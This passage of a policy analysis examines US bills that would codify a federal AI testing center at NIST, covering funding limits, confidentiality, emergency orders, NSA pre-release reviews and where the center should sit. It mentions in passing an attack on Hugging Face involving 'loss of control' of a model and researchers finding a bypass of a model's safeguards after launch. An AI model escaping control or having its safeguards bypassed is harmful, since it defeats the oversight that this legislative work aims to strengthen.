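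The bills could also make the Center more secretive. Under the committee bill, the Center's director could publish evaluations but would need a company's consent to release information the company provided. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would give developers some of the protection they lack today, although it's unclear whether "regulate" would cover an FTC lawsuit. Under the Senate bill, only the company and the Center could see material the company marks as confidential. Read literally, this would prevent the Center from showing it to the NSA experts on its own TRAINS Taskforce.

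Lieu's bill has the best safeguard against political editing. It would let staff and outsiders report breaches of NIST's scientific integrity rules confidentially and anonymously. That would help if an official altered a finding, but probably less if an official refused to publish it.

None of these three bills settles the overlap between the Center's cyber tests and the NSA's. The committee bill and Lieu's bill would direct the Center to avoid duplicating other work at NIST, and the Senate bill would direct Commerce to avoid duplicating research by the Energy Department and industry. The committee slightly weakened the Center's independence. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), let the Center define on its own which advanced systems it covers. Six days later, the revised text required the Center to coordinate the definition with the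 White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA.

### The $20 million ceiling

The committee bill would authorize twice the Center's regular budget, but only a fifth of what Obernolte thinks it needs. Transformer reports that lawmakers tried to raise the amount closer to $100 million, but a House procedural rule kept them from formally offering their amendments. Under the rule, an introduced bill cannot authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million in this case. The Great American AI Act could include a larger figure because its sponsors never introduced it.

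Such a ceiling keeps other committees from promising money that the appropriators don't expect to provide. But this one is below the $27 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Congress has funded the Center since 2024 without an authorization that names it, so the ceiling might not limit spending in practice. The rule doesn't apply in the Senate, and the House's new majority can change it in January.

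The larger draft would authorize $100 million per fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives the period as 2027 to 2029. That is enough time to hire staff and build computing capacity, if Congress also appropriates the money.

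The committee bill also allows the hiring of up to 15 experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. This could matter nearly as much as the extra $10 million to a small office that competes with AI companies for staff.

### Power over developers

The Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Developers that didn't comply could owe up to $1 million a day. The Center would license and oversee the auditors, but Transformer notes that developers wouldn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations.

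On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill based on the draft's safety provisions. It would give the licensing job to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to issue rules on auditors and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to the under secretary, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such incidents include "loss of control" of a model, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted.

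The bill's strongest power is the "emergency order" described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary of commerce could use it to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unlike an export control, such an order could stop a dangerous internal test.

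If Congress passed both this bill and the committee bill, the Center would test models, an under secretary would license auditors and BIS would restrict exports, all within Commerce. Someone would have to make those offices share information with each other.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the main role to the NSA. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine covered models before release. The review would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats and take 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. Commerce would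 write the rules. The bill would close the gap in mandatory testing for biological and chemical risks, but it would not resolve the NSA's conflict of interest.

Another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board in CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, without assigning civil or criminal liability (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board would fill an investigative role that nobody had after the Hugging Face attack. But CISA also advises companies on security, so the board might have to examine its parent agency's advice.

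### Who would have decided in June 2026

The four codification texts would have left the June decisions on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same hands.

The committee bill comes closest to changing how officials decided. Under it, the Center's director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office. If it had been law, Chris Fall could have cited it to join the Friday calls before the order against Anthropic. But officials could have replied that a few hours of urgent calls weren't an interagency process, and the bill sets no penalty for leaving the director out.

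Its confidentiality clause might even have made the Center's findings less useful to Lutnick. If the findings relied on information from Anthropic, he might not have been allowed to use them to restrict the company. He could still have acted on Amazon's discovery, which came from outside the Center.

Neither the Senate bill nor Lieu's bill guarantees the Center a role in White House decisions. The Great American AI Act would have given officials an auditor's report on Anthropic's safety practices but left Lutnick free to ignore it.

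Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would still have been the official to sign any emergency order, but under a legal standard written for dangerous models. On the published evidence, what Amazon found falls well short of an imminent catastrophe. He could also have sent the same export letter, unless Congress had separately limited that power.

Only the Gottheimer bill would have moved the main decision. Anthropic would have had to submit Fable to the NSA by about 10 May to launch on 9 June, and OpenAI would have faced a legal deadline instead of an informal request. But Amazon's researchers found their bypass after the launch. If the NSA had missed it too, Lutnick would still have had to decide whether to withdraw Fable.

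Congress could have done more with a short clause than with any of the codification bills. The clause would require Commerce to get a written assessment from the Center before restricting a model, or within a few days of doing so in an emergency, and to explain any disagreement. Lutnick would still decide, but Congress and the courts could see whether he had followed his own experts' advice. None of the bills is known to contain such a clause.

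### The Center's location

The committee bill allows but doesn't require the secretary of commerce to study whether to move the Center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own. The study wouldn't cover other departments. Transformer cites two people familiar with the committee's talks as saying that some lawmakers have also considered moving the Center to Energy, the Pentagon or State. These lawmakers worry that Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

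NIST has expertise in measurement and routinely publishes its methods. It does not sell products or buy weapons, so developers have less reason to suspect its motives. Its weakness is that the Center's head reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the secretary of commerce, which leaves the testers far from the people who make decisions in a crisis.

A separate Commerce agency would remove one of those layers and could have its own budget line. But it would lose easy access to NIST's laboratories and support staff, and Commerce's conflict of purpose would remain. Developers might share less with the agency if it worked more closely with BIS, which can restrict their products. If it also licensed auditors, as in the June draft, it would need lawyers and inspectors as well as researchers. Its officials could keep more findings secret than NIST's scientists would like, but it would have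 no particular reason to classify everything.

The Energy Department has the strongest technical case for testing AI models because it has supercomputers, laboratories and nuclear secrets. Giving it the job would mean more classified work and less publication. The department would also be testing models from companies it needs as partners in supercomputing.

The Senate bill would provide much of this without a move. NIST and Energy would run a joint program of test facilities, including classified ones at the national laboratories if necessary. The program would cover chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as well as attacks by autonomous agents. But NIST would normally have to reimburse Energy for computing and expertise. Unless Congress provided more money or Commerce waived that rule, the Center could spend much of its small budget on these tests.

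Moving the Center to the Pentagon would remove the duplicate cyber test and let the Center work alongside the NSA's hackers in existing secure facilities. But it would also remove the best candidate for an independent check on the NSA. The Center would join a department that buys frontier models, can use the flaws those models find for espionage, and excludes Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Developers would have good reason to wonder whether a test was meant to protect the public or to win a contract dispute.

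The State Department has experience negotiating with other governments and verifying arms agreements, which would help if countries ever agreed to limit certain models. It would have to borrow most of its technical staff. It could share results with allies but would probably keep sensitive ones secret during negotiations. Diplomats might also soften a finding about a Chinese model to get a deal.

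The British AI Security Institute gained influence without compulsory powers. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This suggests that access to decision-makers and enough money matter more than which department houses an institute. For now, it seems best to leave the Center in NIST, give it access to the Department of Energy's facilities, and require officials to consult it before they restrict a model.

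### Companies, civil society and opponents

OpenAI supports a better-funded Center. Anthropic wants more requirements for developers, and in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues. The companies' best argument is that tests with known standards and deadlines let developers plan ahead, which they can't do for a phone call that leads to an export order a few hours later. Large developers can also afford such tests more easily than small rivals, although the FRONTIER Act limits its licensed audits to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

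Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-auditor model, argues that competing verifiers can adapt faster than a test fixed in law. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This is a sensible criticism of the emergency order, which would otherwise leave the government few options between a report and a shutdown. Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about weapons risks, but private auditors could still check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

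Other civil society groups focus on state laws. Labor groups and AI safety advocates have criticized the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. They have good reason to object to losing existing protections while the federal replacement is still being set up. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the opposing argument that one national baseline would spare developers from differing state rules and better support innovation.

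Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The best argument against a stronger federal tester is that test results are still too uncertain, so a mandatory threshold could delay harmless models and pass dangerous ones. Developers might also volunteer less information. These are strong reasons not to let the Center license models, but they aren't reasons to oppose giving it a secure budget or requiring officials to hear its findings.

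Some politicians on the left think strengthening the Center would fall far short of what is needed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Their best argument is that if the danger is as great as some developers say, an office that depends on those developers' permission can't be the main safeguard.

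### Prospects after the elections

In September, Obernolte hoped to combine his bills into one package for a House vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had yet reached the floor. On 24 November, Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before 3 January, but there has been no sign of a vote since. Congress could also attach a bill on the Center to the annual defense act, but the reported deal on that act concerns chip exports.

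Neither the Senate bill nor Lieu's appears to have had a committee vote. The Great American AI Act is effectively finished. The last action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records for the FRONTIER Act is its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A bill that Trump opposes therefore has little chance of becoming law, even with strong Democratic support.

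That favors a modest bill. Members of both parties have sponsored bills that would write the Center into law, and the administration has requested more money for it. A new version of the committee bill could pass with a higher funding authorization, but it would probably have to avoid anything resembling licensing. The Senate bill's sponsors could also reintroduce it, but Cantwell has since published her own framework, which would require developers to report serious incidents promptly.

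Proposals for compulsory powers are less likely to pass. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The Gottheimer bill has a Republican co-sponsor, but its mandatory review contradicts the voluntary approach in Trump's June order. Lieu now plans to push a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophes. His earlier bill could still serve as a basis for codifying the Center, though its $10 million would not increase the Center's funding.

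Congress also has to decide which of its committees is in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.
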